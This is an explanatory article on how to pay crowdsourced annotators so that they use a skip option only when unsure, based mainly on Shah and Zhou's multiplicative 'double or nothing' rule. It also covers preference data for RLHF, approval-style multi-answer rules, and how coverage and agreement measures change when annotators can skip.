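# Incentive design for skip options in crowdsourced labelling and human preference data

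## What is a skip option, and why does its reward matter?

A skip option is a button that lets a person decline to answer an item. It is used in crowdsourced labelling, in which a company or research group splits a large job, such as naming what is in a hundred thousand photographs, into small questions and pays many people over the internet to answer them. The answers are mostly used to train and test machine-learning systems. An annotator is anyone paid to label items or compare responses, and the requester is whoever posts the work and pays for it. An interface without a skip option is a forced choice, which means the annotator must answer every item.

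Annotators are often unsure. Someone who sees a foggy photograph and the question "Is this the Golden Gate Bridge?" may have only a hunch. If she has to answer, she guesses, and the dataset records her guess in the same way as an answer from someone who knows the bridge well. A skip option, which lets her decline to answer, could keep the guess out, but only if she uses it when she is unsure. That depends a good deal on what she earns by skipping, because she will keep guessing if a skip pays too little and skip questions she could have answered if it pays too much.

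### How annotators earn their money

During most of the research on this problem, the best-known labour market for labelling was Amazon Mechanical Turk. It ran for 21 years and paid people a few cents at a time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Amazon shut it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026).

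While Amazon Mechanical Turk was running, its *FAQs* described the terms for annotators. Each task had a stated reward. After an annotator submitted her answer, the requester had 30 days to approve it and pay, and could reject it if he believed it was wrong. Requesters could also add bonuses at their discretion. An annotator who could not do a task could return it without harming her rating, but she earned nothing for it. Returning a task was therefore a kind of skip option with a reward of zero.

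Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, observe that in a typical set-up an annotator's pay grows with the number of tasks she completes, so she answers questions she is unsure about and the error rate goes up.

A requester who wants to pay only for correct answers usually doesn't know which answers are correct, since that is why he is hiring annotators. The standard solution is to use gold questions, whose answers he already knows. He mixes them unmarked among the others and bases pay on how the annotator does on them. In Shah and Zhou's model, a task has $N$ questions, $G$ of them gold, at random positions that the annotator does not know. Since any question might be gold, she has reason to treat all of them as if they counted toward her pay.

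Requesters also use gold questions to decide who may keep working. Toloka, a labelling platform, called them control tasks. In one example from its documentation, an annotator who got fewer than 75% of them right lost access to the project. The first check came after seven control tasks.

### The rule for one question

Take a single question with three payments: $r$ for a right answer, $w$ for a wrong one and $s$ for a skip, where $r$ is larger than $w$. Let $p$ be the annotator's confidence, meaning the probability she gives to her best answer being correct. If she answers, she expects to earn

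$$p\,r + (1-p)\,w,$$

and if she skips she gets $s$ for certain. Answering pays more when the first amount exceeds the second. Subtracting $w$ from both sides leaves $p(r-w) > s-w$, and dividing by $r-w$, which is positive, gives

$$p > \frac{s-w}{r-w}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one nothing. The right-hand side is then $s/10$, which is zero if the skip is unpaid. In that case, even a slim chance of being right makes answering worth more on average than skipping, so an annotator who cares about money will never skip.

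A skip worth 3 cents gives annotators no reason to skip a question with two options. Their confidence in their answer cannot fall below 1/2, because an annotator who gave "yes" a 40% chance would give "no" 60% and answer "no". *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) uses the same lower bound in its model. Even a coin flip earns 5 cents on average, so a skip worth 5 cents or less never pays more than answering.

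| Pay for a skip (right answer 10 cents, wrong answer 0) | Confidence above which answering pays more | What happens on a two-option question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 0 | She always answers |
| 3 cents | 0.3 | She always answers |
| 5 cents | 0.5 | A pure guess and a skip earn the same |
| 7 cents | 0.7 | She skips when less than 70% sure |
| 9 cents | 0.9 | She skips when less than 90% sure |
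| 10 cents | 1 | She skips unless she is certain |

With four options, the chance of being right by random guessing drops to 1/4, and a skip starts to matter once it pays more than 2.5 cents. A requester who copies a skip payment from one kind of task to another can easily end up with a skip option that workers have no reason to use.

The usual pay per completed item is worse still. It makes $r$ and $w$ equal, so the division is undefined, but the annotator still earns the flat rate by answering and $s$ by skipping, however confident she is. As long as the flat rate is higher than $s$, she should answer everything. She also gains nothing by picking the answer she thinks more likely.

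A requester could in principle pay nothing for a skip and fine annotators for mistakes. If a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one incurs a fine of 20 cents and a skip pays nothing, the formula gives $20/30$, so an annotator should skip whenever she is less than two-thirds sure. But Shah and Zhou note that crowdsourcing platforms let requesters pay people and do not let them impose penalties. This means $w$ cannot be negative, so a skip must pay something to give annotators a financial reason to choose it over guessing.

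Annotators have more at stake than money. Losing access to a project after too many wrong control answers works something like a negative $w$. Platforms can also penalize skipping. Toloka called skipping an indirect indicator of the quality of responses, and its documentation showed requesters how to block anyone who skipped ten pages of tasks in a row. That limit is loose, and skipping a page differs from skipping one hard item on it, but the rule still pushes the effective $s$ below zero, which is the wrong direction for a requester who wants people to admit they are unsure.

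### Choosing the threshold first

A designer normally works through the formula backwards. She starts from a skip threshold $T$, the confidence below which she wants annotators to skip an item, and solves for the skip payment:

$$s = T\,r + (1-T)\,w.$$

In words, a skip should pay exactly what an answer at confidence $T$ earns on average. A payment rule is incentive-compatible when the behaviour the designer wants also maximises the annotator's expected pay. Here, the designer wants her to skip when her confidence is below $T$ and give the answer she thinks most likely when it is above $T$. At exactly $T$, she may skip or give that answer. Shah and Zhou prove that every incentive-compatible rule must satisfy a version of this equation for each gold question, with the results on the other gold questions held fixed. With one gold question, their condition is the equation above.

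They also describe the simplest extension to many gold questions, which is to add up the rewards for each one. If a perfect annotator is to earn a dollar over ten gold questions and $T$ is 0.7, each right answer earns 10 cents, each skip 7 cents and each wrong answer nothing. Mixing in items that are not gold doesn't change the threshold, provided the requester pays for skips on gold questions only. If one item in ten is gold and the annotator cannot tell which, her expected pay for answering and for skipping both fall to a tenth, so whichever was higher is still higher. But if the requester paid 7 cents for every skip and rewarded right answers only on gold questions, an answer she was certain of would earn 1 cent on average, and she would earn more by skipping every item.

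Shah and Zhou take $T$ as given and leave requesters to choose it based on their budget, the quality they need and how they will combine several annotators' answers. A higher $T$ lowers coverage, the share of items that annotators answer. Ding and Zhou point out that annotators will guess unless skips are paid, but the requester gets no label for a paid skip. In their cost model a skip costs the same as a label, so at 60% coverage the requester pays for about 1.67 responses per label.

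Paid skips also attract people who do no work. Under the additive rule above, an annotator who skips all ten questions without looking at them earns 70 cents of the dollar, while one who flips a coin on every two-option question averages 50 cents. This flaw is part of the case for Shah and Zhou's preferred rule, which multiplies scores across gold questions instead of adding them.

### Preference data

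The same question arises with preference data, a newer kind of annotation. These data show which of two or more model responses a person judged better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard format, in which each record holds a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces with a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and with an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Developers often reduce these ratings to a record of which response won. A tie is a judgement that the two responses are about equally good, so it differs from declining to judge. An annotator may have several reasons for not choosing.

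Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. They then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model stands in for the annotators during this training, which is why Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives. A careless or arbitrary judgement can do harm beyond its own comparison because it also shifts the scores of other responses.

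Most reward models get from comparisons to scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{q_A}}{e^{q_A}+e^{q_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A-q_B)}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, A's chance of winning is 1/2. A one-point lead raises it to about 0.73, and a two-point lead to about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The basic formula allows only two outcomes, A wins or B wins, so it can't represent a comparison that the annotator skipped.

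Pay for this work does not always follow the Mechanical Turk model. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* relays a report by 404 Media on contractors who compare four ChatGPT responses at a time and score each from 1 to 7; one said they earned more than $50 an hour. A plain hourly wage makes $r$, $w$ and $s$ equal, so workers have no financial reason to guess or to skip. Time limits can restore a reason to guess, by making a quick pick safer than a slow, honest attempt to decide. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor says her client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

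Sometimes a project removes the skip option. In December 2024 Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who rated responses of Google's Gemini model. Under the old guidelines, they were to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they could not skip these prompts and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not know. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. Google has a point about format, since a rater without medical training can see that an answer about drug doses is badly laid out. But the contractor's objection seems correct when the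 rater must judge whether the doses are right.

### When there is no right answer

Unlike the dose example, much preference data contains no fact that somebody could check. Shah and Zhou restrict their theory to questions with precisely one correct answer, such as whether a picture shows the Golden Gate Bridge. An annotator who says "yes" to a picture of another bridge is wrong. Lambert's example in *Lecture 8* is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models, and there is no answer key for which is better. Liu and colleagues describe this as a basic difference from image classification, since preference data typically has no "true label" because annotators may legitimately prefer different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more everyday example, a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose.

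Human preference data can also involve questions with correct answers. Lambert points out that in some domains, such as mathematics, a program can check which response is correct. He also points out that the winning response is often only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. A single comparison can involve both correctness and other qualities, as when one response is more accurate and the other is clearer.

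The one-question formula assumes that a correct answer exists, because $p$ is the probability that the annotator's best answer is correct, and $r$ and $w$ are the payments for being right and wrong. The goldfish poems have no correct answer, but a requester can still declare one the winner and use the pair as a gold question. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first poem and he marks that one as correct. An annotator who prefers the second and says so then earns $w$. If she understands the scheme, she will choose the poem she expects him to have marked, and skip when she cannot guess. The formula still describes her behaviour, but $p$ is now her confidence that she has guessed his choice.

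Such a gold question is also poor at catching carelessness. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who either attends to a comparison and gives a label that is like a random draw from the whole population's preferences, or doesn't attend and flips a coin. On the 60/40 poems, the attentive annotator matches the majority 60% of the time and the coin-flipper 50%. On a clear photograph of a bridge, the rates might be 95% and 50%, so the requester would need far more poems than photographs to tell the two annotators apart. Even an attentive annotator may have had no view about the poems until someone asked her. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often produce such judgements without holding any real opinion.

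## Which payment rule makes annotators skip only when unsure?

The additive rule gets annotators to skip at the right confidence, but it also pays a good deal to people who skip everything or guess. Shah and Zhou found a rule that keeps the same skip threshold but pays such people much less. It multiplies scores instead of adding them, and they proved that under one mild extra condition no other rule works.

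### The multiplicative rule

Each gold question gets a score. A right answer scores $1/T$, a skip scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The requester multiplies the $G$ scores together and scales the result:

$$\text{pay} = \kappa \times \alpha_1 \times \alpha_2 \times \cdots \times \alpha_G + \mu_{\min}, \qquad \kappa = (\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min})\,T^G.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the score on gold question $i$, $\mu_{\max}$ is what a perfect annotator earns and $\mu_{\min}$ is the least anyone can earn. A perfect annotator's scores multiply to $1/T^G$, so the factor $T^G$ in $\kappa$ brings her pay to $\mu_{\max}$. In the examples below, $\mu_{\min} = 0$.

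For the annotator, $\kappa$ is a starting balance. With $T = 0.75$, three gold questions and an 80-cent maximum, she starts with $80 \times 0.75^3 = 33.75$ cents. Each right gold answer raises the balance by a third, first to 45 cents, then to 60, then to 80. A skip leaves the balance unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero, even if she got the others right. The additive rule with the same threshold and maximum pays 26.67 cents for each right answer, 20 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer.

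| Results on three gold questions | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| 2 right, 1 skip | 60 cents | 73.33 cents |
| 1 right, 2 skips | 45 cents | 66.67 cents |
| 3 skips | 33.75 cents | 60 cents |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | 0 | 53.33 cents |
| 2 skips, 1 wrong | 0 | 40 cents |
| 3 wrong | 0 | 0 |

Someone who guesses at random on two-option questions has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right, so she earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under the additive rule.

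Shah and Zhou illustrate the rule with $T = 1/2$, three gold questions and the same 80-cent maximum. The reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with every right gold answer and drops to zero after a wrong one, hence "double or nothing". This version is easy to explain to annotators, but it's an odd choice for their running example, a yes/no question about a bridge. Confidence in the likelier answer to such a question can't fall below 1/2, so skipping never pays strictly more than answering. The version works as intended with three or more options. Yes/no questions need a higher $T$. When Shah and Zhou tried the rule on photographs of bridges, they used 2/3, so the bonus grew by 50% with each right answer.

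### Why answering above the threshold pays best

Take the case where every question is gold. The annotator chooses which questions to answer, and she earns something only if all those answers are right. If her beliefs about different questions are independent, she multiplies her confidences to get the chance of that. Her expected pay is therefore

$$\kappa \times \frac{p_1}{T} \times \frac{p_2}{T} \times \cdots$$

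with one factor for each question she answers and none for the ones she skips. A question on which her confidence is above $T$ contributes a factor greater than 1, so answering it raises her expected pay. A question below $T$ contributes a factor less than 1, so she does better to skip it. When she does answer, the factor is largest if she gives the answer she thinks most likely.

Say her confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with $T$ still at 0.75. Answering the first two and skipping the third gives her a 72% chance of 60 cents, or 43.2 cents on average. Her average falls to 34.56 cents if she also answers the third, and to 40.5 cents if she answers only the first.

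In practice only a few questions are gold, and she doesn't know which. The calculation above applies whichever $G$ questions are gold, so her best plan is always to answer when her confidence is above $T$ and skip when it is below. Because this plan is best for every possible set of gold questions, it is also best on average. A fixed minimum payment doesn't change her best plan, because she gets it whatever she does.

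### Why no other rule will do

The additive rule is also incentive-compatible, so that property doesn't distinguish the two rules. The extra condition is Shah and Zhou's no-free-lunch axiom, which says that an annotator who answers at least one gold question and gets all her gold answers wrong must receive the minimum payment. The axiom is weak because it doesn't require the minimum payment for a random guesser, who gets about half of yes/no questions right, though a requester might well want to pay her the minimum too. The additive rule still fails it, since two skips and one wrong answer earn 40 cents.

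To prove that only the multiplicative rule passes, they first establish what every incentive-compatible rule has in common, with or without the axiom. Write $f$ for the payment as a function of the results on the gold questions, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a skip and −1 for a wrong answer. Their Lemma 4 states that for any one gold question, whatever the results on the others,

$$T f(\ldots, 1, \ldots) + (1-T) f(\ldots, -1, \ldots) = f(\ldots, 0, \ldots).$$

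With one gold question, this is the equation $s = Tr + (1-T)w$ again. With several, what the annotator earns on this question also depends on how her other answers turn out, which she doesn't know when she decides. Answering and skipping must still be worth the same to her at confidence $T$, but that only shows that the two sides are equal on average over those outcomes. The lemma is the stronger claim that they are equal for each outcome separately.

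Two gold questions are enough to see how to close the gap. Let $D(x)$ be the left side of the equation minus the right side for the second question, when the result on the first is $x$. Suppose the annotator answers the first question with confidence $p$. Equality on average means

$$p\,D(1) + (1-p)\,D(-1) = 0,$$

and it has to hold for every $p$ between $T$ and 1, because the same payment rule must work for annotators with any of these confidences. The left side is a straight line in $p$. A straight line that is zero along a whole interval is zero everywhere, including at $p = 1$, which gives $D(1) = 0$, and at $p = 0$, which gives $D(-1) = 0$. With more gold questions the line becomes a polynomial in several confidences, but the reasoning is the same. A further induction covers the case where only some of the questions are gold.

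Now add the axiom, and take three gold questions and a minimum payment of zero. One wrong answer and two skips must pay nothing, so $f(-1,0,0) = 0$. Apply the lemma to the second question:

$$T f(-1,1,0) + (1-T) f(-1,-1,0) = f(-1,0,0) = 0.$$

Neither payment can be negative and both weights are positive, so both payments are zero. Once she has got the first question wrong, getting the second one right therefore doesn't help her. Applying the lemma to the third question shows that $f(-1,1,1)$ is zero too. The argument holds for any order of the questions, so one wrong gold answer always means zero pay. For a longer list of gold questions, the proof starts from the case with the most skips and works down one skip at a time.

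That leaves the cases with no wrong answers. The middle term of the lemma is now zero, so $f(\ldots,1,\ldots) = f(\ldots,0,\ldots)/T$, and replacing a skip with a right answer multiplies the pay by $1/T$. If skipping everything pays $\kappa$, then getting everything right pays $\kappa/T^G$. The budget sets the latter at $\mu_{\max}$, so $\kappa$ must be $\mu_{\max}T^G$, which leaves the designer nothing to choose.

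So a requester who only insists on paying nothing to people who get everything wrong ends up paying nothing to people who make one mistake. This can be hard on good annotators. Someone who answers every question and is right 95% of the time has about a 14% chance of earning nothing with three gold questions, and about a 40% chance with ten. Shah and Zhou remark that using more gold questions reduces the variance in payments, which is true of the additive rule. Under the multiplicative rule, more gold questions increase the variance for an accurate annotator, at least while they are a small share of the total. A requester who finds this too harsh can give up the axiom and keep the additive rule's threshold, but will pay more to people who skip or guess their way through.

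### The least a requester can pay for no work

Since a wrong answer never pays less than zero, the lemma also implies that a skip pays at least $T$ times what a right answer would have paid in its place. If an annotator's answers are all right and we replace them with skips one at a time, each replacement leaves at least a fraction $T$ of the previous pay, so skipping all $G$ gold questions must pay at least $T^G\mu_{\max}$. In the example, any incentive-compatible rule with an 80-cent maximum must therefore pay at least 33.75 cents for skipping everything, and the multiplicative rule pays exactly this amount.

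Shah and Zhou prove the same for people who guess. If each question has $m$ options, an annotator who skips $A$ of the gold questions and picks at random on the rest earns

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}\,T^A}{m^{\,G-A}}$$

on average under their rule, and strictly more under any other incentive-compatible rule with the same maximum and minimum. This result does not rely on the no-free-lunch axiom, so it gives a requester a separate reason to prefer the multiplicative rule. To my mind it is the better reason, because saving money on spam is something requesters actually care about and the axiom is only a rough stand-in for it.

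With two-option questions, the formula pays an average of 10 cents for guessing on all three gold questions, 15 cents for skipping one and guessing on the rest, 22.50 cents for skipping two, and 33.75 cents for skipping all three. A worker who wants money for no effort therefore earns most by skipping everything, which at least keeps her guesses out of the data. The requester pays such workers less when there are more gold questions. With ten, skipping everything pays 4.5 cents and guessing on everything pays less than a tenth of a cent on average, while the additive rule still pays 60 cents for skipping and an average of 40 cents for guessing.

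### Why skipping everything cannot pay nothing

A requester might prefer to pay nothing to someone who skips everything. Shah and Zhou's strong no-free-lunch axiom requires this by giving the minimum payment to any annotator with no right answers on the gold questions. It adds only one case to the original axiom, an annotator who skips all the gold questions, but no incentive-compatible rule can satisfy it because the floor of $T^G\mu_{\max}$ is greater than zero.

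The designer wants an annotator whose confidence is below $T$ on every question to skip them all. If doing so pays nothing, she will guess instead, because any answer with some chance of earning money is better.

Shah and Zhou then show that if some questions are not gold, no rule can work even for just the annotators who are above $T$ on at least one question. An argument like the one for the lemma shows that an annotator who answers two questions, one right and one wrong, must earn nothing, whichever questions are gold. If the gold questions include the one she got right but not the one she got wrong, her results on them are one right answer and otherwise skips. The rule must therefore pay nothing for those results, so someone who knows the answer to exactly one question has no reason to give it.

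The exception is when every question is gold, which makes no sense for labelling but could suit an exam or a set of forecasts that the organiser can check later. In that case, a modified rule pays as before if the worker gives at least one right answer and no wrong ones, and pays the minimum otherwise. It works for anyone whose confidence is above $T$ on at least one question. Someone whose confidence is below $T$ on every question earns the most on average by answering only the one she is most confident about. With confidences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in the running example, she averages 31.5 cents from answering the first question alone and 25.2 cents from answering the first two.

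### Several levels of confidence

A skip option records only whether the annotator's confidence is above or below $T$. Shah and Zhou extend the rule to interfaces where she also reports how sure she is. In their bridge task, the bonus started at 5.9 cents. An answer she marked "absolutely sure" multiplied it by 1.5 if right and by 0 if wrong, one she marked "moderately sure" multiplied it by 1.4 if right and by 0.5 if wrong, and choosing "I don't know" left it unchanged.

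The average multiplier for each choice depends on her confidence:

| Confidence | "I don't know" | "Moderately sure" | "Absolutely sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **1.00** | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.00 | **1.04** | 0.90 |
| 70% | 1.00 | **1.13** | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.00 | **1.22** | 1.20 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.31 | **1.35** |

An annotator should choose "I don't know" when her confidence is below 5/9 (about 56%), "moderately sure" between 5/9 and 5/6 (about 83%), and "absolutely sure" above 5/6. In the version with only a skip option, she should skip below 2/3. The middle level therefore adds answers with confidence between 5/9 and 2/3, which would have been skipped in the simpler interface, but marks them as doubtful.

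A designer works in the opposite direction, from thresholds to multipliers. For two levels she chooses three numbers: the confidence $S_1$ at which "moderately sure" becomes better than skipping, the confidence $S_2$ at which "absolutely sure" would become better than skipping if it were the only alternative, and the confidence $T_2$ at which "absolutely sure" becomes better than "moderately sure". The top level gets multipliers of $1/S_2$ and 0. The multipliers for the lower level, $a$ if right and $b$ if wrong, then follow from two equations:

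$$S_1 a + (1-S_1)b = 1, \qquad T_2 a + (1-T_2)b = \frac{T_2}{S_2}.$$

The first makes "moderately sure" worth the same as a skip at $S_1$, and the second makes it worth the same as "absolutely sure" at $T_2$. Substituting 5/9, 2/3 and 5/6 gives back 1.4 and 0.5. With more levels, she repeats the calculation from the top level down.

The uniqueness result carries over with a weaker axiom, which requires the minimum payment only if an annotator marked all her gold answers with the highest confidence and got them all wrong. Someone who is "moderately sure" and wrong on all three gold bridges keeps an eighth of the starting bonus, about 0.7 cents. The strong axiom fails here even when every question is gold. It would force a wrong answer to pay the minimum at every confidence level, so the annotator would always pick the level that pays most for a right answer, no matter how sure she was. Shah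 and Zhou also caution that adding levels collects more information about what annotators believe but makes their reports noisier.

### What the proofs assume

The guarantees hold if each question has exactly one right answer and the annotator can't tell which questions are gold, knows her own confidence, holds independent beliefs about different questions and wants to maximise her expected pay. The requester must also place the gold questions at random. Annotators who learn to recognise them, for instance by comparing notes, can answer those carefully and guess on the rest. Without gold questions, requesters have to compare annotators with one another, and Shah and Zhou note that such schemes usually offer weaker guarantees.

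The multiplicative rule can reward an annotator for answering at a confidence below the threshold $T$ if her errors are linked. Suppose every answer in a batch depends on how she reads one ambiguous guideline, and she is 70% sure of her reading. Her answers will then be all right or all wrong. With $T$ at 0.75 she should skip, but answering everything gives her a 70% chance of 80 cents, or 56 cents on average, while skipping everything earns 33.75 cents. The additive rule avoids this problem because the average of a sum does not depend on whether its parts are linked. Answering everything would still earn her 56 cents on average, but skipping everything would earn 60. Annotators often misread instructions in a consistent way, so this counts in favour of the additive rule.

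Shah and Zhou call the assumption that annotators know their exact confidence an idealisation, which is partly why they ask for a few broad confidence levels instead of a percentage. They also assume that annotators maximise expected pay. They defend this by noting that each task takes minutes and is worth tens of cents, and that people do tens to hundreds of them a day, so good and bad luck soon average out. This is reasonable for regular Mechanical Turk workers but less so for someone who does a single well-paid batch. They also give a corrected formula for annotators who dislike risk, but to use it the requester has to know how strongly those annotators dislike risk.

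### Selecting several answers instead of skipping

A skip also discards partial knowledge. Suppose one annotator is sure that a picture shows either a cheetah or a leopard, and another is sure it shows either a cheetah or a jaguar. If each thinks her two options are equally likely and $T$ is 0.75, both skip and the requester learns nothing. If they have to choose, he may get one vote for leopard and one for jaguar. If they can each select two options, cheetah is the only answer they share.

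*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) designs a payment rule for an interface where annotators may select as many options as they like. The rule is meant to make each annotator select every option she thinks could be right and no others. No payment rule can achieve this if "could be right" includes any chance above zero. An annotator who is certain must earn more by selecting one option than by selecting two, or she would have no reason to leave out an option she knows is wrong. But then an annotator who gives a second option a tiny chance, say one in a million, also does better by leaving it out, because she gains more from the shorter list than she loses from the risk of missing the right answer.

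They get around this by assuming that people don't hold such fine-grained beliefs. Under this assumption, an annotator either rules an option out entirely or gives it a probability above some known number $\rho$, which must be less than one divided by the number of options. The payment starts at the maximum and falls by a fraction $\rho$ for every extra option she selects on a gold question. If she leaves out the right answer on any gold question, she gets the minimum.

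With $\rho = 0.2$, four options, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, selecting only the right answer each time pays 80 cents. Selecting one extra option on one gold question reduces this to 64 cents. Selecting all four options on all three questions pays $80 \times 0.8^9$, or about 10.7 cents. Shah and colleagues prove that, under their assumption about beliefs, no other incentive-compatible rule pays as little to someone who selects everything.

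The rule still gives sensible incentives if beliefs are finer than assumed. The annotator should go down her options from most to least likely, adding each one as long as it makes up more than a fraction $\rho$ of the total probability selected so far, including its own. Suppose she gives the four options 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The second makes up a third of the total for the first two, and the third makes up only about 8% of the total for the first three. If $\rho$ is between those two values, she selects just the first two options.

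Selecting every option gives the requester as little information as skipping. With two options, the rule for selecting several answers is identical to the multiplicative skip rule with $T = 1-\rho$, because selecting both "yes" and "no" cuts the pay by a fraction $\rho$, selecting only the right answer leaves it unchanged, and selecting only the wrong one reduces it to the minimum. Letting annotators select several answers therefore adds nothing on yes/no questions, but it helps when there are many options and they can rule some out.

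Shah and colleagues also consider asking annotators to select every option they believe has a probability of being correct above a fixed threshold $\sigma$. A suitable rule charges $\sigma$ for each option selected and pays 1 if the right answer is among them, then adds the results over the gold questions and scales the total to the budget. Selecting an option with probability $p$ changes the expected score by $p - \sigma$, so the annotator gains by selecting it only when $p$ is above $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1/2 or more, at most one option can qualify, so the annotator either gives one answer or skips.

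Shah and colleagues tested the approval rule on Mechanical Turk with three tasks, identifying languages, animals and textures, and more than 200 people in each. Annotators selected two or three options in over 40% of responses. In all three tasks, people paid under the approval rule differed from people paid a fixed bonus in how many options they selected and how often these included the right answer, with $p$-values below 0.01. The test treated responses as independent even though each person gave many, so the $p$-values are probably too low. Shah and colleagues left for later work whether combining several annotators' selections gives more accurate final labels.

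## How is annotation quality measured when items can be skipped?

A payment rule can make annotators skip exactly the items the designer wants them to skip and still leave the requester with worse data. The requester has to measure quality to find out, but most of the usual measures mean something different when annotators choose which items to answer.

Suppose an annotator is given 100 two-option items and is right 95% of the time on the 60 easy ones and 55% of the time on the 40 hard ones. Under forced choice, she gets 57 easy items and 22 hard ones right on average, so 79% of her answers are correct. If she can skip items, and skips all the hard ones but answers the easy ones as before, 95% of her answers are correct, although she is no better at the task and 40 items have no label.

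### Errors, coverage and cost

Shah and Zhou report two error rates for their experiments. Attempted error is the share of wrong answers among the items an annotator answered. Error over all items divides the same wrong answers by the total number of items, including the skipped ones. Coverage links the two:

$$\text{error over all items} = \text{attempted error} \times \text{coverage}.$$

Error over all items falls whenever people answer less. An annotator who skips 40 of 100 items at random still gets 21% of her answers wrong, but her error over all items drops to 12.6%. If she skips everything, it is zero. Attempted error, the share of attempted items answered wrongly, is the better measure because it stays at 21% under random skipping. But it also falls when people skip hard items, even if they take no more care over the rest. A low attempted error means that the requester received good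 answers, but he can't tell from it whether the skip option made anyone more accurate.

Error rates are hard to interpret without coverage, the share of items an annotator labels rather than skips, although coverage alone does not measure quality. Coverage can vary a lot between annotators. In GoEmotions, a public dataset of emotion labels, annotators could mark a text as very unclear. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found that the share of texts marked this way ranged from zero to about 12.6% among annotators with at least 100 annotations. Ranking annotators by their error rate on only the texts they labelled would favour those who skip the hard ones.

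If a requester needs a label for every item and tosses a coin for each skipped one, he gets 77 correct labels on average. That is two fewer than under forced choice, because the 55% accuracy of forced answers on those items is slightly better than chance.

Cost per correct label is total spending divided by the number of correct labels. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents and a skip 7:

| Measure | Forced choice | Hard items skipped |
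|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Attempted error | 21% | 5% |
| Error over all items | 21% | 3% |
| Correct labels | 79 | 57 |
| Correct labels after coin flips fill the gaps | 79 | 77 |
| Cost per correct label | 12.7 cents | 15.4 cents |

Forced choice is cheaper by this measure, which ignores the harm that wrong labels do. The 22 correct labels on hard items come with 18 wrong ones, and the requester can't tell which are which. The measure also gives correct labels on easy and hard items the same value, though the requester may need the hard ones more.

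### After combining several annotators

Requesters often combine several people's answers to each item, so they usually care most about the error that remains after aggregation. Shah and Zhou measured this error by repeatedly drawing 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 annotators for each question and taking a majority vote. If the right answer tied for first place, they gave partial credit, such as half for a two-way tie. They drew the same number of annotators with and without the skip option, so the measure accounts for votes lost to skipping.

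In the example, a majority of three forced-choice annotators is right on 99.3% of the easy items and 57.5% of the hard ones, or 82.6% overall. If all three skip the hard items and a coin flip decides those, overall accuracy is 79.6%. Skipping lowers the error rate on attempted items from 21% to 5%, but the final labels are slightly worse because a majority of three weak judgements is still right more often than a coin flip.

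Skips help when annotators know different things. If one of three annotators is certain of the right answer and the other two are guessing, a majority vote is right 75% of the time when all three must answer, and always right when the guessers skip.

The way ties are scored can change which condition comes out ahead. In one set of simulations, Shah and Zhou gave ties an error of 0.4 instead of 0.5, because a requester could collect extra labels for the tied items. Scoring the 40 unanswered items this way raises the skip condition to 83.6%, ahead of forced choice, but the 0.4 doesn't account for the cost of the extra labels.

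### Agreement between annotators

All the measures so far except coverage require knowing the right answers. Requesters who don't know them usually measure how often annotators agree. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. If two annotators make independent errors on a two-option item, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happens on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the easy items and $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$ of the hard ones, or 74.5% of all 100 items. If both annotators skip the hard items, agreement on the remaining ones is 90.5%.

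Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the example, $P_e$ is 0.5, and skipping the hard items raises kappa from 0.49 to 0.81. A common scale calls the first value "moderate" and the second "almost perfect". The formula corrects for lucky matches, but it does nothing about the choice of items.

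Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators comparing two responses picked the same one 72.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.421. Kappa was about the same (0.411) on a yes/no question where only 11.8% of answers were "yes", although those figures imply agreement of about 88%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how common each answer is, was 0.846 for the same answers. Skipping can change the mix of answers, and therefore kappa. If 54 of the 60 easy items are "yes", kappa after skipping is 0.61 instead of 0.81, even though accuracy and percent agreement are the same.

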